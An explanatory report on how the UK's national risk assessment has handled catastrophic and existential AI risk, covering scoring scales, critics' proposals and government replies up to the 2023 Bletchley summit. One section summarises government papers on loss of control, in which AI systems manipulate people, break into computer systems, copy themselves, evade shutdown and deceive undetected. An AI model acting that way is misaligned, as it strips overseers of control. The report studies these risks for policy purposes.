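# Catastrophic and existential AI risk in the UK's national risk assessment: the debate since 2020

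## How the UK assesses national risks

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the UK government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and its interests overseas. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, runs it and publishes a version as the National Risk Register (NRR). Entries range from floods and rail accidents to terrorist attacks and war. Since 2020, academics, think tanks and members of the House of Lords have argued with officials over whether this system leaves out or misplaces the worst harms that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause, up to human extinction. Much of that argument is about details of the method, such as how far ahead assessors look and how severe a scenario they choose to score.

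The government first published a risk register in 2008. Until 2019 it also kept two separate classified documents, a National Risk Assessment of domestic emergencies over five years and a National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) of wider security risks over twenty. The Cabinet Office merged them in its *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) so that it could compare malicious risks directly with accidents and natural hazards, and domestic risks with international ones. The public *National Risk Register* (2023) was the first to follow the structure and content of the classified NSRA, and the government withheld information only where it saw a national security or commercial reason to do so. The latest edition, the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and is intended for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations.

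In 2019 the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat oversaw the national risk assessment. A Resilience Directorate for long-term preparedness and a COBR (Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms) Unit for managing crises later took over its role. The COBR Unit's director had been in post since July 2022, according to a Cabinet Office witness statement (2023) to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. In 2025 the Cabinet Office merged the two bodies into the COBR Directorate, which now leads the resilience system, according to the department's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

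### What the assessment is for

Officials present the NSRA as a planning tool, not as a forecast or a full list of what might go wrong. Very different emergencies can have the same effects, such as deaths, people needing shelter, full hospitals and power cuts. The government therefore builds general capabilities to deal with these "common consequences", and keeps specific plans for the risks it is most worried about.

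The 2019 assessment, for example, turned the scenarios into "planning assumptions", each of which gives the highest level of one consequence that planners should expect from any risk on the list. The assumption for excess deaths was 820,000, the figure for an influenza pandemic. A spell of severe cold and snow might cause up to 3,000 excess deaths, a heatwave up to 2,000 and a period of poor air quality up to 1,500, so the same assumption covered all three. The Cabinet Office added that such flexible arrangements give some protection against risks that nobody has foreseen. It also asked readers to concentrate more on the planning that follows from the risks than on where each one sits on the chart.

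### From horizon scan to sign-off

Each risk has a lead government department, whose secretary of state is responsible for preparedness. The environment department leads on environmental risks, for example, and the health department on human diseases. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords select committee report, describes this arrangement. According to the report, the secretariat had a "refereeing role" in which it checked that departments were engaging with their risks but had no power to audit their plans formally. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government (2025) stated that the Cabinet Office now co-leads on "whole-system" risks such as pandemics and national power cuts, while the lead departments keep their responsibilities.

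Departments first scan their own policy areas for risks. To enter the NSRA, a risk must pass several tests, which the UK government (2024) set out in a method paper that the Covid-19 Inquiry later released. The risk must meet the legal definition of a civil emergency or seriously threaten national security. There must generally be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will occur in the next year. For an attack, assessors can instead rely on credible evidence that somebody has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the UK is vulnerable. The harm must be considerable, and responding to it must be a major challenge.

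A proposed risk must also add something to the list, because the NSRA is a selection of representative scenarios. Under the method paper, a steering group from across government asks whether the risk has consequences that no existing entry captures, or is much more likely than existing entries with similar consequences. Proposals that do not qualify become "risks under review". The listed reasons include a likelihood below the threshold, close similarity to a more likely risk, and too little evidence to assess the risk.

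Once a risk is included in the assessment, the department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for it. The House of Lords committee described this as a subjective judgement, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) describes it slightly differently, as the worst plausible version of the risk after assessors have discounted highly unlikely variations. Departments draw on intelligence reports, data and historical precedent, and can consult scientific advisers, industry and academics. They all follow the same rule so that nobody compares the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

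At the time of the Lords inquiry, the secretariat analysed each scenario and coordinated its review by independent expert groups. The scenario then went back to the department, which filled in a template with data on likelihood and impact, and the department's chief scientific adviser checked the completed template. The full set of templates went to the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, the deputy national security advisers, and committees of officials and ministers for sign-off.

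Departments still own and score the risks, and experts still challenge them. Each expert panel now has an independent chair, according to the Cabinet Office. The government used to redo the whole NSRA every two years, but now reassesses individual risks whenever new evidence requires it.

### The scales

The 2019 NSRA contained about 130 risks. According to the House of Lords committee, assessors scored each one from 1 to 5 for likelihood (the chance that it would occur in the next two years) and impact (the damage it would do). Each extra point on either scale meant a tenfold increase, so a risk with a likelihood score of 5 was about 10,000 times as likely as one with a score of 1.

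Both scales still run from 1 to 5, but the periods and the steps have changed. After a methodology review that began in 2021, the government lengthened the period for non-malicious risks, such as accidents and severe weather, to five years. It kept two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because those threats can change much faster. The table gives the bands from the 2025 edition of the register. The two scores are independent, so a risk can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

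| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Each likelihood column now represents a chance about five times that of the previous one. Deaths also rise roughly fivefold from band to band, while costs still rise tenfold. The top band for deaths has no upper limit, so an event that kills 1,100 people and one that kills 800,000 both score 5 on that measure. The UK government kept the same likelihood bands and two periods for the 95 entries in the current edition (*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026).

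Departments estimate the likelihood of non-malicious risks from historical data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, they assess the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then convert that judgement into a percentage so that both kinds of risk can be plotted on the same chart.

Assessors measure a risk's impact, including deaths and costs, across seven dimensions of harm: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Most dimensions contain several indicators, each scored from 0 to 5, and officials combine the scores into one overall figure. They then plot the risk on a matrix, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side, and add lines to show how uncertain the scores are.

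### One risk through the system: a pandemic

The Department of Health and Social Care owns the pandemic risk. In 2019 its scenario was an influenza outbreak similar to that of 1918. The assessment noted that milder pandemics were more likely and that significantly worse ones were possible. A reasonable worst case is meant to fall between the two.

After COVID-19 the department replaced influenza with an unspecified new pathogen. In the revised NSRA entry, which the Covid-19 Inquiry has also released, the UK government (2024) assumed that half the population would fall ill, that 4% of people with symptoms would need hospital care and that 2.5% would die. That comes to about 1.34 million hospital patients and 840,000 deaths. The scenario is "unmitigated", meaning it does not assume that government measures or changes in public behaviour will slow the spread. In the version the Cabinet Office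 published online, the emergency stage lasts at least nine months.

The next entry in the same document covers a smaller event, the outbreak of an emerging infectious disease. In this scenario, a virus arrives from abroad, infects up to 2,000 people and kills a quarter of them before the authorities contain it.

| Dimension | Pandemic | Emerging disease outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
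| Economy | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Environment | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Essential services | 35 of 45 | 17 of 45 |
| Human welfare | 30 of 35 | 10 of 35 |
| International order | 10 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Security | 13 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Total | 103 of 145 | 48 of 145 |
| Final impact score | 5 | 4 |

The outbreak scored the maximum of 5 on at least one indicator for the economy and for essential services, but its final score was 4, so the final score in this version was evidently not simply the highest mark in any one dimension.

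In its 2026 guide, the UK government gave a future pandemic an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 4, meaning a 5% to 25% chance over five years. The classified entry also lists what a response would need: disease surveillance, contact tracing that can expand quickly, stockpiles of countermeasures, and national and local plans for managing excess deaths. The government has since tested its preparations in what the Cabinet Office called the country's largest ever pandemic exercise.

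### Acute, chronic, catastrophic and existential risks

The matrix includes only acute risks, which the government defines as discrete, time-limited events that call for an emergency response, such as major fires, floods and terrorist attacks. Chronic risks are continuous, long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The government's examples include climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI. It expects to deal with chronic risks by changing strategy and policy, since there may be no single moment that calls for an emergency response.

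The NSRA used to include some chronic risks. Assessors needed scenarios they could score, so departments described these risks as an increase in the problem over a set period, such as a rise in modern slavery. The government removed chronic risks in the review that began in 2021 because it thought they needed their own process and that emergency planners would find a list of acute events easier to use. It now covers them in the *Chronic risks analysis*, first published in July 2025, which groups 26 risks under seven themes. Chronic risks are not on the matrix, and the government considers probability scores less effective for them. At each NSRA update, each department must still show how chronic risks contribute to and worsen the acute events it is responsible for.

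Officials and academics use "catastrophic" differently. In the register, it means an impact score of 5. Failure of the national electricity system has that score, and in 2026 the government raised the loss of drinking water to the same level. Officials also use "catastrophic risks" as a planning category, for which the Cabinet Office writes central operational plans. An event can be catastrophic in either of these senses without affecting the rest of the world.

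Academics usually use "catastrophic risk" to mean a risk of harm on a very large and often global scale. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), writing for RAND, an American research organisation, treated the two together as risks that could threaten human civilisation. They examined six sources: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The House of Lords committee preferred the broader term "extreme risk", for high-impact events that would damage many parts of society and compromise the government's strategic objectives. Its definition includes regional and national disasters as well as global ones.

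Loss of control, a term that applies only to AI, is a situation in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. The term describes how an emergency might come about, whatever its size. A loss of control could be confined to a few computer networks or lead to an existential catastrophe.

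## The first criticisms and the government's reply, 2020 to January 2023

The criticism grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic. The 2017 register had estimated that an emerging infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in the UK. In July 2020 three researchers, Sam Hilton, Toby Ord and Haydn Belfield, told a House of Commons committee that this mistake was part of a wider problem. They worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, university centres that studied threats to humanity's survival. After interviewing civil servants, they concluded that the NSRA systematically neglected risks that were new, unlikely or still some years away.

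The House of Lords then set up a Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, which had close ties to the critics. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) reported that Lord Rees, one of its co-founders, and Lord Browne, a research affiliate, both sat on the committee. Hilton had worked for Lord Rees on the campaign to create the committee. But three serving or former Government Chief Scientific Advisers also gave evidence, and they had serious doubts of their own about the method.

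Only part of the argument was about AI. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues asked the Lords to make sure that the government's process could handle existential risks and global catastrophes, which they defined as events that kill more than 10 million people or, more strictly, a tenth of humanity. They named AI as one of several possible causes. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a 2022 paper from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), was more direct about AI. Ord wrote it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER and Angus Mercer of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank on extreme risks. They warned that human-level AI could have globally catastrophic consequences if its goals did not match human objectives and values.

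In its June 2021 report *Future Proof*, CLTR had asked the government to improve its foresight, track progress in AI research and create a red team, a group that tests an organisation's plans by looking for ways they could fail. It also wanted the Ministry of Defence to change its definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which required something close to human-level intelligence and so covered almost no real system. Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) repeated these proposals in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, CSER's response to a government consultation. They added that officials should continuously measure AI capabilities and the effects of deployed systems, because convening experts from time to time was too slow. They also wanted outside audits and shared incident reports, so that others could check developers' safety claims. The government could have adopted any of these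 measures without putting AI on the risk matrix.

Officials were already reviewing the NSRA method while the Lords committee was at work. The Cabinet Office had commissioned what it called a semi-independent review from the Royal Academy of Engineering, which completed it in September 2021 and made 13 recommendations. The committee reported that December, and ministers replied the following March in *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). They accepted 9 of its 30 recommendations, agreed with the principle of 18, refused 2 and left 1 to another review. The refusals concerned compulsory continuity plans for infrastructure operators and pay for emergency volunteers, neither of which affects how the government assesses risk. The committee's proposals on the NSRA method were among the 18. They listed nine changes, none of which mentioned AI.

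### The time horizon

When the government merged its two assessments in 2019, it also began judging likelihood over two years instead of five. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, objected that this left out technologies that were unlikely to do serious harm within two years but much more likely to do so later. He gave disinformation as an example. It had been growing for years, but the government added it to the register only in 2020, after it had led to attacks on 5G phone equipment.

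Simon Beard of CSER made a similar point at a hearing in January 2021, according to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). He argued that technological risks require action now, although they will not reach their full extent for years. Beard's team had found that the Ministry of Defence assessed new technologies when it bought them, but only under current conditions, without considering how they might interact with whatever else was in use 10, 20 or 30 years later.

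Even a high estimate of existential risk gives a low likelihood score over a short period. Ord's personal judgement is that the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes is about one in six over the next century, though many people would put it far lower. If that risk were spread evenly, it would come to about 0.9% over five years and 0.4% over two, and both figures score 2 out of 5 for likelihood on the current scale. If most of the danger lies in technologies that nobody has built yet, the chance in the next few years is even smaller.

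Roger Hargreaves, then director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended the two-year period. He told the Lords committee that officials could describe a risk in more detail over a short period and were less sure of its direction over a long one. Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, wanted assessors to also record a risk's "velocity", because some risks, especially technological ones, can go from unlikely to likely very quickly.

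The committee asked for a five-year assessment period, with annual updates and more frequent ones for fast-changing risks. It also wanted a 15-year assessment of chronic risks, unlikely risks, the most significant risks and risks with unpredictable timing. Catastrophic AI risk would fit at least one of these categories.

The UK government agreed to assess risks up to five years ahead "where appropriate" and to update them continuously. It kept the two-year limit for malicious risks, so it could assess an AI accident over five years but a terrorist's use of AI over only two. Its response did not address the 15-year assessment.

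Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the committee, raised this in the Lords debate on the report on 12 January 2023. He interrupted the Cabinet Office minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, to ask whether the new method would look beyond five years. According to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), she conceded that "the main focus is on the next five years", said she sympathised, and offered to discuss it with him later. Earlier in the debate, Lord Rees had said that the country might need to plan 20 years ahead because threats such as engineered pandemics and massive cyber attacks were growing every year.

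### Unlikely events with extreme consequences

The critics' second complaint was that the NSRA undervalued very unlikely but devastating events. As part of this complaint, Hilton objected to the open-ended top band of the matrix's impact scale. He calculated that if the bands continued in the same pattern, COVID-19 would already have scored 7 or 8 by February 2021.

Two invented events show what the cap does. Event A has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people, and event B has a 1-in-10 chance of killing 1,000. Multiplying chance by deaths gives expected deaths, a common way to compare risks. The scores below use the bands in the 2025 register and assume that both chances cover five years.

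| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths | 1,000 | 100 |
| Likelihood score | 1 | 4 |
| Impact score for deaths, capped at 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Impact score for deaths, without the cap | 9 | 4 |

Event A is ten times worse than B in expected deaths. On the matrix it appears in the corner for severe but very unlikely events, while B is high on both scales. Each step on either scale is roughly a fivefold increase, so adding the two scores gives a rough ranking by expected deaths. With the cap, A totals 6 and B totals 8, which puts them in the wrong order. Without it, A totals 10 and comes first. If B killed 1,100 people instead of 1,000, both events would score 5 for impact under the cap, and B would outrank A because it is more likely.

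This is a fair criticism of the chart, but a weaker one of the system as a whole. Officials combine deaths with many other kinds of harm, and they do not set priorities by adding two numbers. Vallance warned decision makers not to judge from the matrix how much attention a risk deserves. The cap also does not limit the planning assumptions, which give numbers of deaths instead of scores. A planner who works from those assumptions knows that a pandemic is far worse than an event that kills 1,100 people, though a minister who sees only the matrix may not.

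The critics had a stronger case about risks that never enter the assessment and so have no effect on the planning assumptions. Hilton thought the 1-in-100,000 threshold for entry was too high for disasters that could kill millions, some of which the country could prepare for cheaply. He compared it with nuclear safety, where the regulator asked power stations to keep the risk of killing even one member of the public below a similar level.

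Hilton's other objection to the threshold applies more directly to AI. Assessors can use a cut-off only if they can estimate likelihood reasonably well. They cannot do this for an unprecedented technology, so they may exclude a risk based on a guess. The Lords committee agreed that nobody could accurately quantify the likelihood of many risks, and warned that the matrix could create "a false sense of confidence". Officials still needed some way to decide which speculative dangers to assess, and neither Hilton nor the committee offered a replacement for the threshold.

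Critics also questioned how departments chose the scenario to score. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told MPs in 2011 that planners had considered a form of bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those infected. They found it "almost unpreparable for" and used the 1918 influenza instead, partly because the health service could reasonably plan for that. Hilton, Ord and Belfield argued that scenarios chosen this way reflected what the government could cope with as well as how bad things might get. By the same logic, assessors would pass over an AI catastrophe that no emergency service could manage, however likely it was.

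In its July 2021 consultation on a resilience strategy, the government suggested that it might "not be practicable" for it to plan for statistically unlikely existential risks, and left much of the monitoring to groups such as CSER. Maas and colleagues called this position untenable. They noted that the American and European space agencies prepare for a large asteroid strike, even though it may have only a one-in-a-million chance of happening in the next century. Other risks are small in any year but substantial over a lifetime. They cited a model in which the annual chance of nuclear war could be as high as 1.17%, which would give a child born in 2021 a nearly 60% chance of seeing one in their lifetime. They also asked what the government would do if CSER told it that a risk had grown.

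In its response, the UK government agreed to include more than one scenario for a risk if this would reduce uncertainty and the scenarios would have different effects and need different responses. It did not offer to change the threshold or the five-point scale. The committee had asked for a short separate list of very high-consequence risks, and the government replied that it already developed specific capabilities for the most damaging ones.

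### Assessing one risk at a time

Some critics thought it was a mistake to treat AI as a single risk. Stephen Cave, who ran the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, compared AI to steam power. He told the House of Lords that a committee studying the risks of the steam engine 200 years ago might have worried about exploding boilers and missed industrialised warfare, rapid urbanisation and the rise of communism and fascism. At the time, the register covered cyber attacks and disinformation but not the many ways AI could make other risks worse.

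Cave suggested starting from the outcomes the country wanted to avoid, such as civil unrest or the collapse of critical infrastructure. Assessors could then ask how AI might contribute to each one, for instance by putting many people out of work or making essential systems harder to understand and oversee.

Avin and colleagues proposed a more general version of this approach. They divided an extreme risk into three parts: the vital system that fails, how the damage spreads around the world, and the reasons people fail to prevent or contain it. For a new technology, those reasons might include competition that pushes developers to release something unsafe. A score for one event's likelihood and impact does not show which of the three parts would be easiest to fix.

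The Lords committee heard similar complaints about ordinary infrastructure. Jim Hall, an engineer and climate scientist at Oxford, described tests in which 40% of electricity system failures also caused failures in other systems that relied on it. The committee asked for scenarios in which one failure sets off others. It also wanted a second matrix comparing impact with vulnerability, meaning how badly prepared the country is for a given kind of damage. This would have suited AI well, because assessors can examine the weak points of a power grid without estimating when a dangerous AI system will appear.

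The government replied that it already planned for the consequences that different risks have in common, so the same plan for a power cut would work whether a storm or an AI system caused it. It promised exercises on how risks interact. It also said it would show more clearly how assessments took vulnerability into account, and would consider whether to go further.

This is a good answer for emergencies that the country can recover from. It is much less convincing for an existential catastrophe, where prevention is the only useful preparation and depends on knowing the cause. Sir Mark Walport, a former chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the government used its assessment fairly effectively to handle emergencies and clean up after them, but less consistently to decide how to prevent them.

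### Slow-moving risks

The committee concluded that the NSRA's timescales and impact scores did not suit chronic risks. Lord Clement-Jones applied this criticism to AI in the January 2023 House of Lords debate. He said planning was inadequate for "generational" risks, naming climate change and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks.

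By then the UK government had decided to assess chronic risks separately, with a method designed for them. Baroness Neville-Rolfe told the House of Lords that AI belonged in this group, along with climate change. She said chronic risks needed a different type of response from acute ones. The 2023 register, published a few months later, used the same classification.

This made sense for the gradual changes that Cave described, because the effects of automation on jobs or of AI on politics are hard to capture in a single emergency scenario. It was less suited to the sudden failures that worried Ord and his colleagues, which might call for an emergency response within hours. The minister did not discuss such failures, and she gave no time horizon for the separate assessment.

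In its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, the government had promised to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, and had given the Office for AI, a small government unit, the job of coordinating work across departments to assess it. Maas and colleagues welcomed this and asked ministers to connect that work to the resilience strategy. Without such a link, one part of government could study loss of control over AI while emergency planners had no scenario for it.

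### Secrecy and outside challenge

Outsiders could not check the government's judgements on any of this because the full NSRA is classified. Beard told the House of Lords that it therefore received less scrutiny and peer review than an academic would expect for similar work. Beard also thought the NSRA's origins in national security had shaped its content, with a great deal of attention to attacks, a reasonable amount to accidents and very little to systemic risks.

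Some countries are more open. Switzerland sends its assessment to an independent scientific institute for a second opinion, according to Hilton, and Norway consults widely. The Lords committee, whose members could read a version of the NSRA in 2021, wanted the government to publish that version except where this would create a direct risk to national security.

Critics also wanted someone outside the departments to challenge them. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk paper proposed banking's "three lines of defence" model, in which departments would manage their own risks, a government chief risk officer would hold them to account, and an independent institute would audit the whole system. The Lords committee proposed something similar, an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a chief risk officer. For AI, this might have allowed someone other than the responsible department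 to insist on a more severe scenario.

The government agreed to share as much as possible, but not to create the new office. Baroness Neville-Rolfe said that the latest NSRA had involved "a great deal of external challenge" and that the next public register would be more detailed. Ministers had appointed a head of resilience and would make an annual statement to Parliament. She rejected an independent body like the Climate Change Committee, which advises on and monitors climate policy, because the government considered Parliament's existing committees the best way to hold departments to account. These changes brought more experts into the process, but officials still decided whom to consult and whether to take their advice.

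Several peers doubted that much would change. Lord Berkeley told the House of Lords that the government's reply amounted to a promise to talk about it a bit more "and not do a great deal". Baroness Brinton complained that ministers had too often agreed only with the principle of a recommendation, which left them free to weaken it. These criticisms were a little harsh as far as the method was concerned, since the government did lengthen the assessment period for some risks, allow more than one scenario and publish more detail. But it had made no commitment on the changes that mattered most for catastrophic AI risk: a much longer time horizon, a way to show extreme severity and an independent body to challenge departments.

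The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later examined the same method with far greater powers to obtain documents and question witnesses. Its first report, in July 2024, criticised planners for relying too heavily on a single influenza scenario and for concentrating on the effects of a pandemic instead of ways to stop it spreading. It also found that they had paid too little attention to long-term risks and to the way one risk can set off another. These findings did not concern AI, but they support the critics' general account of how the system failed, since a few plausible changes to the chosen scenario would have covered COVID-19. However, planners in 2019 could learn from the 1918 influenza and the SARS outbreak, while an AI catastrophe has no comparable precedent.

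## AI enters the register, and the Bletchley summit, 2023 to 2024

In August 2023 the government published a new National Risk Register, which discussed AI in a few paragraphs and gave it no score. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, wrote in the foreword that technologies such as AI were bringing opportunities and "a number of risks". The rest of the discussion was in the method chapter's section on chronic risks, alongside climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. A minister had told the House of Lords in January that AI belonged among the chronic risks.

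The UK government wrote, however, that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". Its two examples were more misinformation and disinformation, and weaker economic competitiveness if the country handled AI badly. It also acknowledged "a range of potential risks" without listing them. Most of the remaining text was about policy. The government would host a global summit on AI safety and set up a central risk function to identify and monitor AI risks, as it had promised in a white paper earlier that year. The passage on AI had no figures for harm, whereas the one on antimicrobial resistance included an estimate of 7,600 UK deaths a year and the one on organised crime included a cost of at least £37 billion.

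The register covered 89 acute risks, some of which AI could help cause. Cyber attacks on infrastructure scored 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and larger-scale chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks scored 5 for impact. The passage on AI did not mention either kind of attack, loss of control, or the failure of AI systems inside essential services. This may be partly because officials had finished the underlying assessment in autumn 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that November.

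### Two responses from outside government

CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* welcomed the planned central risk function and the longer assessment period for accidents and natural hazards. But it objected that AI was missing from the acute risks, even though the government had said AI risks could be acute. It gave fairly modest examples of how AI could make accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation worse. Departments could have written scenarios for all three without changing the method.

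CLTR asked for a separate assessment of chronic risks that looked 15 to 25 years ahead and included extreme risks. For each acute risk, it wanted assessors to examine how vulnerable the country was, how quickly the risk could develop and whether existing safeguards worked. It said the register should then name the department or team responsible.

That month CLTR also published a briefing paper, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute. The paper proposed a way to study AI risks without scoring them. It divided the life of an AI system into three stages: design, training and testing; immediate deployment and use; and longer-term spread through society. Policymakers would look for ways harm could begin at each stage and try to stop it as close to its source as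 possible.

Their proposals included more information from developers about their models, systematic analysis of AI incidents, and impact assessments before deployment. They also wanted the government to set "red lines" in critical infrastructure, so that people, rather than autonomous AI agents, controlled functions such as the power supply and the nuclear deterrent. They argued that some controls had to come early because it might be impossible to predict every harm that a general-purpose system could cause when used in many sectors.

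Janjeva and colleagues thought it was often more useful to classify AI risks by something other than whether they were existential. They did not try to quantify risks or compare them with one another. Their approach avoids having to estimate the likelihood of something unprecedented, and it suits a regulator deciding what to ask of developers. But the Cabinet Office cannot use it to decide whether to spend more on preparing for an AI emergency or a flood, and informing such decisions is a large part of what the NSRA is for.

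### The October 2023 papers

The government went much further in three papers it released in the week before the summit. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched them with a speech promising to address people's fears about AI "head on", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. One paper covered the security risks of generative AI up to 2025. The other two, a general discussion paper and a study by the Government Office for Science, covered loss of control at length. Both carried a notice that they were not government policy.

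The UK government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, grouped the dangers into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. On misuse, it said frontier AI would "almost certainly" continue to make attacks easier for less sophisticated groups, but it was more cautious about how much easier. Models could give instructions for laboratory work, but experts disagreed about how much this added to the danger of biological weapons, and studies had not yet shown whether models helped an attacker more than a web search did. In cyber attacks, the models of the time saved skilled attackers some work but often gave wrong or unhelpful answers.

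The paper described two ways to lose control. In one, people gradually hand important decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or more effective, until taking control back becomes too costly or risky. No developer has to intend this, and no AI system has to resist. In the other, AI systems actively work to increase their own influence. The paper set two requirements for this:

- **Disposition.** The system must tend to act in ways that reduce human control, either because someone has instructed it to or because it has goals its developers did not intend.
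- **Capability.** It must be able to succeed despite people's attempts to stop it. The paper looked at three relevant abilities: manipulating people, breaking into computer systems, and copying and adapting itself without help.

AI would also need control over important systems, such as military or financial ones, for the result to be catastrophic. In 2023 the paper found early signs of some of these abilities, but not enough to pose a significant risk.

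The gradual route fits the government's definition of a chronic risk quite well, while an AI system that broke into power or financial networks would be an acute emergency. The paper therefore gave officials a reason to assess loss of control as both, although it did not discuss the register's categories.

The paper expressed the likelihood of losing control of AI by describing how experts disagreed. Many thought it very unlikely, and some critics thought the subject distracted from present harms. Many others considered loss of control a real possibility that could be permanent and catastrophic. The paper called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and recommended more research.

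*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), by the UK's Government Office for Science, drew on more than 50 experts and discussed human extinction more directly. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI that was misaligned, meaning that its goals conflicted with human interests, or inadequately controlled. It added that many experts thought this very unlikely and saw few plausible ways it could happen. To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to gain control of critical systems, overcome safeguards and avoid being switched off.

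The study listed three possible routes to catastrophe. A highly autonomous system might pursue a harmful goal. One company might gain such a lead that its model, or others built on it, ran several key systems, which then failed in unexpected ways. Or people might become irreversibly dependent on systems they did not understand. Experts also disagreed about when the first AGI would arrive, with estimates ranging from 2025 to 2070 and some saying never. The study warned that many of those predicting an early arrival had a commercial interest in AGI.

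This wording would not have been enough to get existential risk into the NSRA. A lack of evidence to rule out a risk does not show that it meets the 1-in-100,000 threshold for entry. One can reasonably argue that the burden of proof should be reversed when the possible loss is so large, but the government would have had to change its entry rules to act on that argument.

### Scenarios without scores

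The Government Office for Science described five plausible versions of the world in 2030 rather than estimating probabilities. It considered quantitative forecasting limited because forecasts depend on assumptions and can omit factors such as regulation and public attitudes. Its staff worked with more than 30 experts to identify five major uncertainties: what AI could do, who controlled it, how safe it was, how widely people used it, and how well countries cooperated. They then built the scenarios by combining different outcomes for each uncertainty.

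| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Powerful open-source agents that plan and act for themselves | Severe cyber attacks, accidents, terrorists seeking biological weapons |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Capable but fairly narrow systems, mostly run by large companies | Unemployment, poverty, unfair decisions |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems from many suppliers | Fraud, espionage, misuse on a scale that overwhelms the authorities |
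| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A system that its developer calls AGI | Undetected deception, uncontrolled self-improvement |
| AI disappoints | Limited progress since 2023 | Mistakes, bias, misuse against vulnerable people |

All five futures are difficult because the staff deliberately left out new government action and any largely benign outcome. Policymakers could then test whether a proposal would help in several of them.

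The 2030 scenarios have a different purpose from the NSRA's reasonable worst-case scenarios, which departments must be able to score. They have no death tolls or probabilities, and the one closest to an existential catastrophe stops before anything catastrophic happens. A minister could use them to think about regulation, but a hospital or an electricity company could not use them to plan for an emergency. For that, a department would have had to take one event, such as a cyber attack by autonomous agents, and work out its effects.

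### What the summit changed

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. They said risks could come from intentional misuse or unintended problems of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They did not define "catastrophic", mention human extinction or say how likely such harm was.

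Loss of control also had its own session at the summit, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). Another summary warned that nobody can withdraw an openly released model if it turns out to have dangerous capabilities. Ministers told Parliament that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio would lead an international "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI.

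The most lasting domestic change was the AI Safety Institute, which the government created from an existing AI taskforce and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, a law firm's note on the summit, listed the institute's three main functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information with other organisations and countries. It was supposed to be ready to assess models due for release the year after the summit. In 2021 researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had asked the government to measure AI capabilities continuously, and the new institute could do much of this.

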